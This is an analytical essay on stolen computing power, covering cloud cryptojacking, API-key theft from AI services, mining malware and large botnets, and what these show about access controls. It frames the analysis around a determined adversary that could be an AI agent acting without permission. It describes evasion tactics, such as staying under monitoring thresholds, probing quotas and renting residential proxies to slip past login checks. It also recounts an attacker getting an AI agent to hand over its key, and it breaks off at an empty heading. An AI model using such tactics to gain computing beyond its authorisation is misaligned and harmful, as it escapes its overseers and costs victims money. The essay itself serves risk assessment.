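# Stolen computing power: what cryptojacking, botnets and cloud-account abuse show about access controls

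## The question and the units needed to answer it

Theft of computing power means running programs without permission on computers that someone else owns or pays for. In autumn 2024, an attacker guessed the password of an administrator account at the U.S. Agency for International Development (USAID), created a second account from it, and used both to mine cryptocurrency on machines the agency rented from Microsoft. The bill was about $500,000, according to FedScoop's *Even the US government can fall victim to cryptojacking*, and the agency learned of the attack from Microsoft.

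Cryptojacking is the use of someone else's computer or cloud account, without permission, to mine cryptocurrency. Mining means performing the huge numbers of calculations that a currency's network rewards with new coins. Most cryptojackers are individuals or gangs out for money, and they first have to get past access controls, which are measures that decide who may use a computer or service and how much, such as logins, identity checks, quotas and spending caps. If ordinary criminals regularly obtain computing without paying, how well should we expect those controls to work against a determined adversary? By that we mean an attacker who wants computing for its own sake, keeps trying after failures and is not put off by low profit. This could be a government or an AI agent acting without permission.

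USAID began enforcing multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity on top of the password) for every account, and continuously monitoring its cloud security alerts, only after the theft. The theft is therefore evidence about controls as customers actually run them. By itself, it doesn't show whether the same controls would have stopped the attacker if they had already been in place.

### Base rates and comparable cases

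A sensible starting point is how often something has happened before, and on what scale. Forecasters call this a base rate. Beck's *When Should You Deviate From the Base Rate?* defines it as a measure of how common an occurrence is in some population.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman liked to explain the idea with a story against himself, which Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023) reprints. About fifty years earlier, he was writing a school textbook with colleagues and asked each of them to write down when they would hand it in. The guesses ranged from a year and a half to two and a half years. He then asked the group's curriculum expert, who had just made one of those guesses, how similar groups had fared. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken roughly seven to ten years.

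It is fairly clear which past cases to look at for textbooks, but often it is not. As Hajek points out in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, an event's probability can change with how one classifies it. This is a serious problem for stolen computing. Among all computers that have ever run a hidden miner, the typical theft is part of one ordinary machine's computing power. Among the cloud customers whose losses Microsoft investigated for a 2023 analysis, the charges passed $300,000. Charles Parks belongs to an even smaller class of people who kept stealing for months. He defrauded two cloud providers of more than $3.5 million worth of computing between January and August 2021, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme*.

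Kahneman's advice was to try several reference classes and to think harder if they disagree. The classes here disagree by orders of magnitude, and none contains many determined adversaries. A miner gives up on a machine once it is more trouble than it is worth, which suggests that the record understates what a more stubborn attacker could take. But a miner can use almost any machine, and an attacker with a more demanding purpose cannot, so the record could instead overstate what that attacker could take.

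Whichever class one picks, it includes only thefts that somebody noticed and reported. The National Academies' *Cybercrime Classification and Measurement* (2025), an expert panel's study for the FBI, lists reasons why so many crimes of this kind are missing from the statistics. Victims may not know about them, companies fear for their reputation, and people see little point in going to the police if the police can neither recover the loss nor catch the offender. The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* likewise warns that it covers only the breaches that organisations identified and were willing to report. The National Academies panel adds that a crime that spreads across a network has no natural unit, so one analyst may count machines where another counts accounts or people. Better reporting would not solve that problem.

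Recorded cases probably overrepresent thieves who take a lot of computing power, because careful thieves are harder to detect. Palo Alto Networks' *What Is Cryptojacking?* recounts that attackers at Tesla found an administration console with no password and kept their miners' processor use low enough to stay under the company's monitoring thresholds, until an outside security audit found them. A busy company will notice a half-million-dollar bill but may not notice the use of a few per cent of its machines.

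Failed attempts are also rarely published. FedScoop mentions one from 2019, when hackers found another federal agency's cloud credentials on a public web page and tried them without success. Without a count of attempts, nobody can work out how often the controls work, which would be the most useful figure to have. Much of the published detail also comes from firms that sell security products and have an interest in large figures. The record therefore gives only a rough minimum for what thieves have managed, and some of the dollar amounts are open to doubt.

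### Chips, instances and clusters

A central processing unit (CPU) is the general-purpose chip in every laptop and server. It runs a few streams of instructions at a time, each very fast. A graphics processing unit (GPU) has thousands of simpler units that calculate side by side. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, but most of the arithmetic in AI can also be split into pieces that run at once. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* explains that this makes GPUs far more effective than CPUs for both training a model and inference, which means running the finished model.

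Miners use both CPUs and GPUs, but GPUs are vastly better for some currencies. GPUs also differ in hash rate, the number of mining calculations they make per second. Microsoft found that on one variant of Ethereum, an Nvidia T4 managed about 25 million and an Nvidia A100 175 million, a sevenfold gap that would be lost in a simple count of chips. Thieves favour Monero, a currency that suits CPUs, because most cloud machines have no GPU, according to *The Real Cost of Cryptomining* (Lang, 2022), a study from the security firm Sysdig. Much cryptojacking therefore happens on hardware that is nearly useless for large AI models.

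Cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out computers by the hour or the second. The usual unit of rental is an instance, a virtual computer that runs on part or all of a physical server. A customer can start one with a single command. A quota is the provider's limit on how many machines one account may run, or how many requests it may make, at a time.

Large AI models need linked GPUs. The standard version of Nvidia's H100, a chip designed for AI, has 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make it up), stored at one byte each, fills 1,000 gigabytes, so its operator must spread it over at least thirteen H100s, which must exchange intermediate results for every word the model generates. Fast cables inside a data centre can carry that traffic, but a home internet connection is thousands of times slower. Training the largest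 models takes far more hardware, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes systems of more than 100,000 AI chips. Cryptocurrency mining doesn't need linked machines, because each one guesses on its own and reports the occasional success, so ten thousand scattered computers mine about as well as the same ten thousand in one building.

### Five routes to unpaid computing

The simplest route is to hijack a machine, such as a laptop, server or router, so that it runs the thief's program without its owner's knowledge. The attacker has to get past only that machine's own defences, and sometimes it has none. Lang describes a group called TeamTNT that looked for servers whose management interface accepted commands from anyone on the internet. No provider checks the thief's identity or payment card. If the hijacked machine stands alone, no quota applies either, and only the hardware limits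 how much computing power the thief can use. A set of hijacked machines that an operator controls remotely is a botnet.

In an account takeover, the thief uses a real customer's cloud account after obtaining its credentials (the passwords, keys or tokens that prove their holder may use a service). This gets the thief past the login, and also past the identity and payment checks, which the real customer has already passed. AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2* describes one such campaign, which began in November 2025. (AWS is Amazon's cloud business, and the post also promotes its detection product.) The thieves exploited no flaw in the service. They looked up how many machines each account's quota allowed, tested their permissions with trial commands that launched nothing, and had miners running within ten minutes of getting in. They configured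 groups of machines to start at 20 and grow to as many as 999, then launched more machines directly to use up the rest of the quota.

The quota was therefore the remaining control, but it can be raised. Microsoft notes that requests for an increase go through review, which makes them risky for thieves, yet it saw quotas rise up to a month before thieves used the extra capacity.

A thief with no stolen credentials can open a fraudulent account, using a false or stolen identity or payment card and not intending to pay. This defeats the identity check and exploits the practice of letting customers use computing before they pay. Parks registered many accounts under various names and companies, then persuaded the providers to raise his limits. He told one of them that he was building an online training company to serve 10,000 students at once. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, neither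 the company nor the students existed, and he deflected the providers' questions about odd usage and unpaid balances.

The best target for a thief who wants to run AI is a GPU cluster, a group of GPU servers that work together over fast links. To break in, the thief has to get past the network barrier or the login that protects the software assigning the cluster's work. MITRE ATT&CK's *Resource Hijacking* (2024), an entry in a public catalogue of attack methods, cites the ShadowRay campaign, in which attackers used the GPUs of compromised machines to mine cryptocurrency. If the owner has bought the hardware outright, the theft won't show up as a jump in a cloud bill.

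The last route, stealing an API key, doesn't require taking over a machine. An API key is a credential in the form of a text string that lets a program use a service and charges the use to the key's owner. Using or reselling another customer's paid access to a hosted AI model is called LLMjacking, after "large language model". The key serves as the program's login, so once it is stolen, the only remaining controls are any limits on use or spending. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, lost a key this way in March 2026. One of its researchers had put an app online whose login check had silently failed, and an attacker asked the AI agent inside for its key. This kind of thief gets a model's answers but no control over the chips, and so can't load a different model or mine cryptocurrency.

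According to MITRE ATT&CK, preventive controls cannot easily stop compute hijacking because it abuses ordinary features of a system. That seems right about a thief who is already inside and whose commands look much like a customer's. But it understates how much these controls can do to keep thieves out, because the accounts lacked multifactor authentication in nearly all the takeovers that Microsoft's incident responders had observed.

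### Devices, computing, bills and income

Published accounts of these thefts nearly always give a size, but the sizes measure different things. The table sets out four cases as FedScoop, the U.S. Department of Justice, Lang and METR describe them.

| Theft | Devices | Computing delivered | Victim's bill | Thief's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USAID, 2024 | not given | not given | about $500,000 | not given |
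| Charles Parks, 2021 | not given | not given | more than $3.5 million, unpaid | nearly $1 million |
| TeamTNT, to 2022 | over 10,000, allegedly | not given | about $430,000, modelled | about $8,100, traced |
| METR's key, 2026 | none | not given | nothing, for use worth about $600,000 | not given |

The column that matters most to a determined adversary is empty, and filling it from the others is risky, as the TeamTNT row shows. Dividing the traced income by the alleged number of devices gives 81 cents per device. Either the group held most of those machines briefly, or the machines had little computing power, or much of the money went to wallets that Sysdig never found (Lang thinks it probably missed some). Sysdig calculated the $430,000 from the price of rented Amazon instances rather than from invoices. It measured the cost of mining one Monero coin on them, about $11,000, and applied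 that to the roughly 40 coins it had traced. Lang's result, that victims pay $53 for every dollar the thief earns, therefore depends on Amazon's prices and Monero's price in 2022. For Parks, who mined several currencies in 2021, the ratio was about 3.5 to 1. An estimate of computing power from income could be wrong by a factor of fifteen if it used the wrong ratio.

Device counts are also misleading because some hijacked devices do little or no computing. MITRE ATT&CK lists other uses for them, including selling the victim's network bandwidth and sending spam. In METR's case, the bill doesn't show how much was stolen, because the model's developer had given METR the credits for free.

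Computing power is commonly measured in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would deliver the same amount. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, calculates this by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is equivalent to about 2.3 H100s, so a thousand of them make about 2,300 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI chose the H100 because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. The measure is based on chips' published specifications, so actual performance can be lower, and it doesn't account for whether the chips are connected to each other. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's AI computing power at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026.

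### Time held

How much a thief gets also depends on time held, the time from the thief's first use of a machine or account to the loss of it. METR's attacker had three weeks. Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* describes another thief who, in February 2026, used a stolen key to Google's Gemini models for about two days and ran up some $82,000 in charges to three developers in Mexico. METR's attacker took less per day, $29,000 compared with around $41,000, but seven times as much in total. METR says it was slow to notice because its staff were used to heavy use and spurious error messages, no invoice was coming, and the key could not carry a spending cap, a limit at which the service stops. It has since added spending alerts where it can, but these only send a message and do not stop the service.

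An H100-equivalent measures the computing power someone holds at one moment, much as horsepower measures the power of an engine. Multiplying that figure by time gives the computing used over a period. A hundred H100s for ten days and a thousand for one day both come to 24,000 H100-hours. The two are nearly interchangeable for a miner, but not for someone running a large AI model, which needs enough linked chips at the same time and stops running when it loses them.

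Many published figures obscure this distinction. TeamTNT's 10,000 devices are the total for a whole campaign, and the group may have controlled far fewer on any given day. Parks's scheme lasted eight months across numerous accounts, but the Justice Department's announcement does not state how long a typical account lasted. That duration would be more useful than the $3.5 million total to an adversary who must move a running model each time an account closes.

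## Cryptocurrency-mining malware on hijacked computers

The earnings from mining malware, which cryptojackers install on hijacked computers, are unusually well documented because the thieves have to tell a third party where to send their money.

### How a stolen processor earns money

A mining program takes a batch of recent transactions (a block), adds a trial number and runs the result through a hash function, a formula whose output nobody can predict without doing the calculation. If the output is low enough, the block is valid and its finder receives new coins. If not, the program tries another number. Each attempt has the same tiny chance of success on any processor, so a slow machine earns less than a fast one but still earns something. The thief doesn't need to find a customer for the computing, because the network pays whoever finds a block.

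A single computer mining alone would wait a very long time to find a block. *Digging into Browser-based Crypto Mining* (2018) measured a 2013 MacBook Pro at 20 hashes per second, when Monero's whole network was making about 462 million. At that rate, the laptop would find a block about once in 88 years. Miners therefore join a mining pool, a service that combines many computers' attempts and splits the rewards according to the work each has done. The pool measures that work by counting outputs that meet an easier target than a block requires. In an example from *Web-based Cryptojacking in the Wild* (Musch, Wressnegger and colleagues, 2018), about one attempt in 256 meets the easier target. Members submit every output that does, and the pool credits them with 256 attempts for each. It then pays the member's wallet, the address at which its owner receives coins.

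Each hijacked computer earns little. Musch and colleagues assumed that an average computer calculates 80 hashes per second. At the rates that Coinhive, a browser-mining service, paid in May 2018, it would have earned about nine cents for a full day of mining. A desktop drawing 100 watts uses 2.4 kilowatt-hours in a day, which costs more than nine cents in most countries. Mining this way therefore makes sense mainly for people who don't pay for the electricity, and only if they have many machines.

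Hijacked computers are no use for mining Bitcoin, because ordinary computers can't compete with specialised chips (ASICs). Monero's developers set out to keep ordinary computers competitive. CryptoNight, the hash function Monero used in 2018, constantly reads and writes two megabytes of memory. Ordinary processors do this quickly because they have fast memory built in, so a specialised chip gains much less than it does with Bitcoin. Musch and colleagues got 115 hashes per second from a desktop processor, 35 from an iPhone's and 12 from a cheap phone chip with too little fast memory. Monero has since moved to RandomX, which also favours ordinary processors over GPUs, according to *SoK* (2021), a survey of cryptojacking malware.

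Monero also hides the sender, recipient and amount of every payment, which suits criminals. Its price rose from $13 to $300 a coin during 2017 (*Truth in Web Mining*, 2018), just as the practice was spreading quickly.

### Reading the thieves' wallets

Monero hides transaction details on its public ledger, but many mining pools publish how much they have paid to a given wallet. A mining program has to give the pool a wallet address or some other identifier when it connects, so anyone who finds that address in a piece of malware can look up what these pools have paid the thief.

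For *A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem*, Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil (2019) gathered about 4.5 million malware samples dating from 2007 to 2019, mostly from the scanning service VirusTotal and the security firm Palo Alto Networks. Each sample is a distinct file, so the total doesn't show how many computers were infected. A thief can produce thousands of variants of one program, or infect thousands of computers with a single file.

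The researchers generally kept a file if at least ten antivirus products flagged it as malicious and it showed signs of mining, such as contact with a known pool. They used a list of legitimate mining programs, which thieves often use unmodified, to avoid counting those programs themselves as malware. That left about 1.2 million files, of which 1,017,110 were miners and the rest were helpers, such as programs that download the miner.

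The researchers then extracted wallet addresses from the files' code and from records of what the files did when run in an isolated test environment, including the commands they issued and the network traffic they sent. This produced 16,050 different identifiers from 103,894 samples.

One thief may use many wallets, so Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil grouped the samples into campaigns. They linked two samples if both paid into the same wallet, came from the same parent program or download address, disguised a pool behind the same alternative web address, or used the same proxy. A proxy is a machine that gathers the results from many infected computers and passes them to the pool as if they came from one. This grouping produced 11,387 campaigns across all currencies. Each campaign may be the work of one gang, or of several that rent the same infrastructure.

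Finally, between July 2018 and April 2019, the researchers looked up every wallet at every large pool that published payments. They found 2,235 campaigns that had received a total of about 741,000 Monero, or 4.37% of all Monero in circulation (the figure in the paper's abstract is "over 4.4%"). They valued it at $58 million, using the exchange rate on the day of each payment when they knew the day and an average of $54 a coin otherwise.

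A few campaigns took most of the money. The largest had received 163,756 Monero, about 22% of the total, and the top ten had about 60%. The big earners had also lasted much longer:

| Monero received | Campaigns | Active for less than a year | Active for at least four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| under 100 | 2,013 | 69.6% | 0% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 154 | 11.0% | 3.2% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 53 | 1.9% | 9.4% |
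| over 10,000 | 15 | 0% | 53.3% |

Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil conclude that antivirus firms had not dealt with the threat properly, which seems right given that eight of the fifteen highest-earning campaigns had run for four years. But these figures cover whole campaigns and don't show how long a typical computer stayed hijacked.

The payments also don't show how many computers were mining. A pool operator told the researchers that 5,352 internet addresses had connected for one of the largest campaign's seven wallets and 8,099 for another. These counts are only a rough guide to the number of computers, because a home computer's address can change and a whole office can share one. Together, the two wallets had received about 1,646 Monero, only 1% of the campaign's takings.

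### Cutting off the money

The researchers reported the wallets they found to the largest pools, some of which refused to act. One pool that cooperated would ban only wallets with many connections, and a thief can hide the number of connections by using proxies. Users of underground forums, where a ready-made Monero miner cost about $35, advised keeping to fewer than 2,000 machines to escape notice. In October 2018, the cooperating pool banned two wallets belonging to the largest campaign, and the operator moved to another pool.

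Changes to Monero's hash function seem to have hurt the thieves more. The currency's developers make these changes to keep specialised chips out. An honest miner only has to install an update, but a thief has to update every hijacked machine. After the change of April 2018, only 27.6% of the campaigns were still active. The share fell to 10.7% after a second change that October and 3.5% after a third in March 2019. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil treat this as evidence that frequent changes would discourage criminals. That's plausible, but the percentages exaggerate the effect. Most small campaigns lasted less than a year, so many would have ended by those dates without any change. The last figure also comes from only a few weeks of data, and some operators may have been slow to update.

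Both measures cut off the thief's income but leave the thief with access to the machine. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil note that an outdated miner keeps running on the victim's computer, producing results that no pool will pay for. Someone who wanted the computing power for another purpose would not have needed a pool.

### How far to trust the 4.37%

Several omissions lower the estimate. Some pools publish nothing about payments, including MinerGate, where the researchers found 4,980 email accounts mining. They also missed malware that detected a test environment and hid its behaviour, and malware that fewer than ten antivirus products recognised, unless it shared a wallet with a file they had already caught. The study did not cover mining in web browsers.

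Other errors inflate the estimate. If a criminal also mined on their own computers with the same wallet, the study would have counted those coins as illicit. Some mining programs donate a few per cent of their work to the developer, whose wallet also receives donations from honest users. The researchers excluded 14 such wallets by hand but may have missed others. These errors look smaller than the omissions, so I would read 4.37% as the minimum share of coins mined by thieves.

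The thieves' share of the Monero mined does not set a minimum for their share of the computing, because a coin took far fewer hashes to mine when the network was small. The network adjusts the difficulty of mining so that someone finds a block about every two minutes, however many machines are taking part. Neither the number of coins a campaign received nor their dollar value is a good guide to how much work its machines did. Four of the ten largest campaigns began in 2014, and one of them received 32,886 Monero, worth only $53,000 at the time of payment. Another of the ten, which began in 2016, received 22,520 Monero worth $5 million.

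No later study seems to have repeated the estimate for the whole currency, and the old percentage can't be assumed to hold now because both the hash function and the mix of miners have changed. *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero* (2025) found that one pool, Qubic, produced an average of 23.38% of the blocks during the period it studied, and about half for a few short spells. An entrant of that size would shrink the thieves' share even if they were doing as much mining as before. Even though Qubic operated openly, the study had to infer its hash rate from its blocks because measuring the machines directly was too difficult.

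### Mining in web browsers

Thieves have also mined on computers without installing anything. In September 2017, Coinhive released a script that a website's owner could add to a page to mine Monero on visitors' processors while the page stayed open. Coinhive kept 30% of the proceeds and passed on the rest. It presented the script as an alternative to advertising, but many sites ran it without asking visitors, and attackers planted it in sites they had broken into. According to *A first look at browser-based Cryptojacking* (2018), Coinhive later offered a version that required the visitor's consent, but this version never attracted the same attention.

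In 2018, Musch and colleagues measured how common this was by sending an automated browser to the front pages of the million most popular websites. They flagged 4,627 sites that kept the processor unusually busy or used programming features typical of miners. They then revisited those sites one at a time and watched each for 30 seconds without interacting with it. An ordinary page should be nearly idle by then. On 1,939 sites, about one in 500 of the original million, a single function was still using at least 10% of the processor, and the researchers classed these as active miners. They then searched for the same code on other sites and found miners that were broken or waiting for a click, which brought the total to 2,506.

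Other researchers got very different results. Holz, Perino and colleagues (2020), in *A Retrospective Analysis of User Exposure to (Illicit) Cryptocurrency Mining*, list estimates of mining on 0.01% to 0.87% of sites. Much of the gap comes from what each team counted. Some checked only front pages, and some followed links within a site. The team with the highest figure counted a site even if it only linked to another site that mined.

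A mining script also earns nothing unless people visit the page and stay on it. Holz and colleagues therefore studied traffic instead, from North American university networks with more than 100,000 users and from a European mobile operator with tens of millions of subscribers. They found that few people came across a mining site, and those who did spent very little time on it.

The income was correspondingly small. Musch and colleagues estimated that the average mining site earned $5.80 a day from about 25,000 daily visitors, who each stayed roughly three minutes. The highest earner, a film site with 1.3 million daily visitors, made about $340 a day. These figures depend on commercial estimates of web traffic and on the assumed mining rate of 80 hashes per second.

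*Digging into Browser-based Crypto Mining* provides an independent check. Its researchers repeatedly requested mining puzzles from Coinhive's servers, then searched Monero's public ledger for the blocks that solved them. Coinhive's users were finding about 8.5 of the network's 720 blocks a day, or 1.18%, which implies about 5.5 million hashes per second. If the average from Musch and colleagues held for all 1,939 active sites, those sites together would have computed about 10 million hashes per second. Roughly half of them used Coinhive, which would put its share at about 5 million, surprisingly close to the estimate from the ledger.

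### Why browser mining shrank

Coinhive closed on 8 March 2019, saying that the service "isn't economically viable anymore". The price of Monero had fallen by as much as 85% in a year, and the company also blamed a change to the currency. Later that year, Varlioglu, Ozer and colleagues (2020), in *Is Cryptojacking Dead after Coinhive Shutdown?*, rechecked 2,770 sites that other researchers had found mining in 2018. Only 24 were still mining, a fall of 99%.

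That percentage applies to a fixed list of old sites. Some may have stopped mining before Coinhive closed, and the list could not include sites that started afterwards. When Varlioglu and colleagues searched the web for the eight scripts still in use, they found them on 632 sites. Still, a manual check of 500 sites from the old list suggests that the closure itself stopped some mining. The owners of 58 of them had not removed the script, but it earned nothing because it was still trying to reach Coinhive's defunct servers.

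Coinhive's closure had such a large effect because browser mining depended on the company. It supplied the script, the servers and the payments, and *Digging into Browser-based Crypto Mining* found it on 75% of mining sites. Most of its rivals ran modified copies of its code. Thieves could have switched to one of them but had little reason to. Even at the prices of May 2018, Musch and colleagues calculated that one of the world's largest pornography sites could earn about $50,000 a day from mining, compared with $81,000 from ordinary advertising. Browser makers and companies had also begun blocking the scripts, though the blocklists that Musch and colleagues tested missed many of the mining sites the researchers had found.

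Browser mining ends when the visitor closes the page. Malware installed on the machine can restart after a reboot and keep mining for months, which helps explain why it outlived Coinhive.

### Counts of blocked attacks

Security firms often illustrate the growth of cryptojacking by reporting how many attempts their products blocked. Varlioglu and colleagues cite Symantec, which blocked about 16 million in 2017 and 69 million in 2018. Because these attempts were blocked, the roughly fourfold rise doesn't measure growth in the amount of computing thieves took.

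The figures for 2017 and 2018 aren't comparable, because Coinhive only launched in September 2017. If most of that year's attempts came after the launch, Symantec was blocking about 4 million a month in late 2017 and a little under 6 million a month in 2018, an increase of less than 50%.

A more basic problem is that the attempts Symantec blocked gave thieves no computing power. The count also rises when the firm gains customers or improves its detection, even if thieves do nothing new. A web page that someone opens for ten seconds counts the same as a server that could have mined for a year, and one person who keeps returning to the same page could add dozens to the total.

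Coinhive's hash rates, a rough check on actual mining, suggest a decline, whereas Symantec's totals suggest growth. Coinhive reported a peak of 13.5 million hashes per second in September 2017, about 5% of Monero's network at the time. By the middle of 2018, its average was below 6 million. The true fall was probably smaller than these figures suggest, because they compare a peak with an average. A useful trend line would track the hash rate of illicit miners from year to year, but nobody appears to publish one.

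### PoeLLM and the record up to 2026

The most recent large case is PoeLLM, a botnet described in October 2026 by Black Lotus Labs, the research team of the network company Lumen Technologies. It had compromised more than 3,400 servers since April, according to *PoeLLM malware has assembled a sweeping botnet* (Kapko, 2026). Most of the servers ran open-source AI software, such as LiteLLM, which passes requests to AI models, and Ollama, which runs models on the owner's machine. Hundreds of others ran a PDF converter or a tool for software developers.

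The attacker scanned the internet for servers that accepted connections from anyone, then sent the vulnerable ones a request that made them download the malware. Each infected server could scan for more victims. To find its control server, the malware downloaded a poem that the attacker had posted on the code-sharing site GitHub. It converted four of the poem's words to numbers, which together formed the server's internet address. The attacker could switch control servers by editing the poem, and did so about a dozen times.

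None of this required a very sophisticated break-in. LiteLLM's developers had released an update in April that probably closed the hole, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say*. *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the attacker began scanning widely only in May. On that timeline, many owners could have kept the attacker out by installing the update or by not exposing the software to the whole internet.

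Many of the victims ran AI software, but the attacker may not have gained access to AI chips. A server running LiteLLM may only forward requests to models elsewhere, and Ollama can run small models on an ordinary processor. Black Lotus Labs told Kapko that the malware might let its operator abuse AI models on the infected servers, but its researchers had so far confirmed only that the malware mined cryptocurrency and scanned for new victims.

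The news reports give neither a hash rate nor any earnings for PoeLLM. The infected servers connected to Kryptex, a Russian mining service, which presumably knows how much work it paid for. The number of servers is a poor guide to how much they mined, because thieves often limit their miners, as those at Tesla did. Akamai, an internet infrastructure and security company, analysed a Monero miner that ran on Ollama servers and used no more than 50% of the processor. It sent its work through a decentralised pool, which has no single operator who could ban the wallet. If PoeLLM's operator set the same limit, 3,400 servers would mine only as much as 1,700 running at full speed. The 3,400 figure is also a running total, as is the 10,000 devices reported for TeamTNT.

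## Botnets of routers, cameras and television boxes

PoeLLM, with 3,400 servers, is a small botnet. The largest ones contain a million or more household devices. Most of these are cheap models that have no password or still use the factory default, and their owners rarely update them. Their processors are too weak to earn much from mining. The cheap phone chip that Musch and colleagues tested would have earned little more than a cent a day at 2018 rates, so operators of these botnets mostly make money by selling other things.

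### Mirai and the code it left behind

Mirai, which appeared in 2016, scanned the internet for routers, cameras and video recorders and tried a short list of factory passwords on each one. Its operators used the devices for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many machines send a target more traffic than it can handle. Its peak size is usually estimated at about 600,000 devices, based on counts of the internet addresses scanning for victims. Restarting a device removed the malware but left the device vulnerable, and other infected machines soon found it again.

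U.S. prosecutors won convictions against Mirai's three administrators in 2017. By then the source code had been on a public hacking forum for a year, and other criminals were building on it. *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint* (Peterson, 2026) names four later variants that Peterson investigated as a federal agent. The affidavit concerns a fifth, Kimwolf, which grew several times larger than Mirai almost a decade after the code was released.

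### BADBOX 2.0

Many of the devices in the BADBOX 2.0 botnet came with the malware already on them when their owners bought them. They run the open-source version of Android without Google's security protections, according to Google's *We’re taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025). HUMAN Security's *The BADBOX 2.0 Operation* lists phones, tablets, television boxes, digital projectors and car entertainment systems among them. (HUMAN sells protection against online fraud.)

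Estimates of the botnet's size differ by a factor of ten. HUMAN Security identified more than a million devices, up from 74,000 in the original BADBOX, which defenders disrupted in October 2023. Claremont Graduate University (2025) dates that count to January 2025 and adds that more than a third of the infected devices HUMAN observed were in Brazil. The FBI reported "millions" that June, and Google reported more than 10 million in July. The botnet may have grown that fast, or Google's figure may be a running total, like TeamTNT's 10,000, that includes boxes since thrown away.

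The operators first made money from advertising fraud, by loading hidden adverts and faking clicks. They stopped after countermeasures made it less profitable, according to HUMAN Security. One group, MoYu, also sold the use of the devices as residential proxies, which pass a customer's traffic through a device in someone's home so that it seems to come from that household.

HUMAN, Google and other companies cut more than 500,000 devices off from their controllers, according to the Particle.news summary *Global BADBOX2.0 Botnet Infiltrates Over One Million IoT Devices*. That would be up to half of the botnet by HUMAN's count but only a twentieth by Google's. Google also sued the operators in a New York federal court in July 2025. KrebsOnSecurity's *Who Operates the Badbox 2.0 Botnet?* (2026) reports that Google and the FBI were still trying to identify them six months later. By then BADBOX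 2.0 was at least three years old, according to Claremont's timeline, which begins in 2022.

### Counting Kimwolf

Kimwolf grew out of Aisuru, a botnet that emerged in late 2024. Aisuru's operators used it to seed Kimwolf in October 2025, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026), the site of the journalist Brian Krebs. A home router normally protects the devices behind it by blocking uninvited connections from the internet. Kimwolf's operators got around this through residential proxy services. A flaw in some of these services let customers reach other devices on the proxy's home network, and many of those devices accepted commands from anyone who could reach them. About two-thirds of the infected devices were Android television boxes.

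*Kimwolf Exposed*, by the Chinese security firm XLab, gives the best-documented count of infected devices. XLab gained control of one of the web domains that the devices contacted for instructions, then recorded the internet addresses of those that connected. *A Broken System Fueling Botnets*, by Synthient, an American startup that sells data on proxy networks, gives a second count. Synthient tracks Kimwolf through the services that resell the infected devices' internet connections.

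| Period | Kimwolf addresses observed | Observer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 December 2025 | about 1.36 million | XLab |
| 4 December 2025 | about 1.83 million | XLab |
| 5 December 2025 | about 1.5 million | XLab |
| 3 to 5 December, without repeats | about 2.7 million | XLab |
| one week | about 12 million | Synthient |

The count of IP addresses rises with the length of the period measured, because home IP addresses change. Synthient estimates that the 12 million addresses belonged to roughly two million devices, or about six addresses per device in a week.

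XLab concluded that Kimwolf had infected more than 1.8 million devices. The count must have missed some, because XLab had taken over only some of the control domains and many television boxes are off at night. Two boxes in one home also share an address, so they are counted as one. But if addresses change as often as Synthient's figures imply, even a one-day count includes some devices twice. The two firms used different methods and both arrived at about two million, which makes the estimate somewhat more credible.

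XLab's count peaked on 4 December partly because someone had taken down several of Kimwolf's usual control servers that day, and devices that could not reach them tried XLab's domain instead. The operators then gave their devices new control addresses, and XLab's daily count fell by nearly 90% within weeks, to about 200,000. XLab attributes the fall to the new addresses, which left most of the botnet outside its count.

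Official figures are no more precise. Prosecutors said in a May 2026 statement, reprinted by Alaska Native News, that Kimwolf had over a million devices. The internet company Cloudflare estimates between one and four million for Aisuru and Kimwolf together, according to VPNCentral's *Mirai-based botnets are getting bigger, faster, and more useful to cybercriminals*. Adding separate estimates for the two would count some devices twice, because XLab found both kinds of malware on the same batch of devices. The highest figure, 36.6 million, comes from a mocking draft email that Peterson attributes to the alleged operator, who had reason to exaggerate.

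### Bandwidth and home addresses

XLab confirmed that the Kimwolf botnet took part in a December 2025 attack that reached nearly 30 terabits per second. Peterson puts that at about three times the previous record. Spread over two million devices, it is about 15 megabits per second each, which many home connections can manage.

Most of the commands XLab recorded were for relaying customers' traffic, which needs little processing power. Kimwolf's operators offered unlimited use of their proxies for $1,400 a month, according to Synthient. They also seem to have been paid to install another company's bandwidth-selling software on the hijacked devices.

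The two lines of business, proxies and attacks, interfered with each other. In a January 2026 message that Peterson attributes to the alleged operator, the writer complains that the proxies fail whenever someone launches an attack, and considers removing the attack functions. Peterson explains that attacks overload the infected devices until they stop responding, a common problem in botnets descended from Mirai. A cheap television box typically has a gigabyte or two of memory, enough for only the smallest AI models.

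Buyers pay for home internet addresses because they are hard for websites to block. Blocking one may shut out the household that owns the device, or whichever household gets the address next. In another message in the affidavit, the sender boasts of more than 700,000 addresses in the United States and jokes that nobody can ban the whole country. HUMAN Security lists account takeovers and fake account creation among the crimes that BADBOX 2.0's proxies made possible. Synthient connected to the bandwidth-selling software on Kimwolf's devices and saw many attempts to log in to email servers and popular websites with stolen passwords.

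These botnets therefore help thieves get past access controls elsewhere. A cloud provider may treat a login from an unfamiliar country as suspicious, but a thief with a customer's password can rent the IP address of an infected device in the customer's city. The address does not help the thief get past multifactor authentication.

### Takedowns and recoveries

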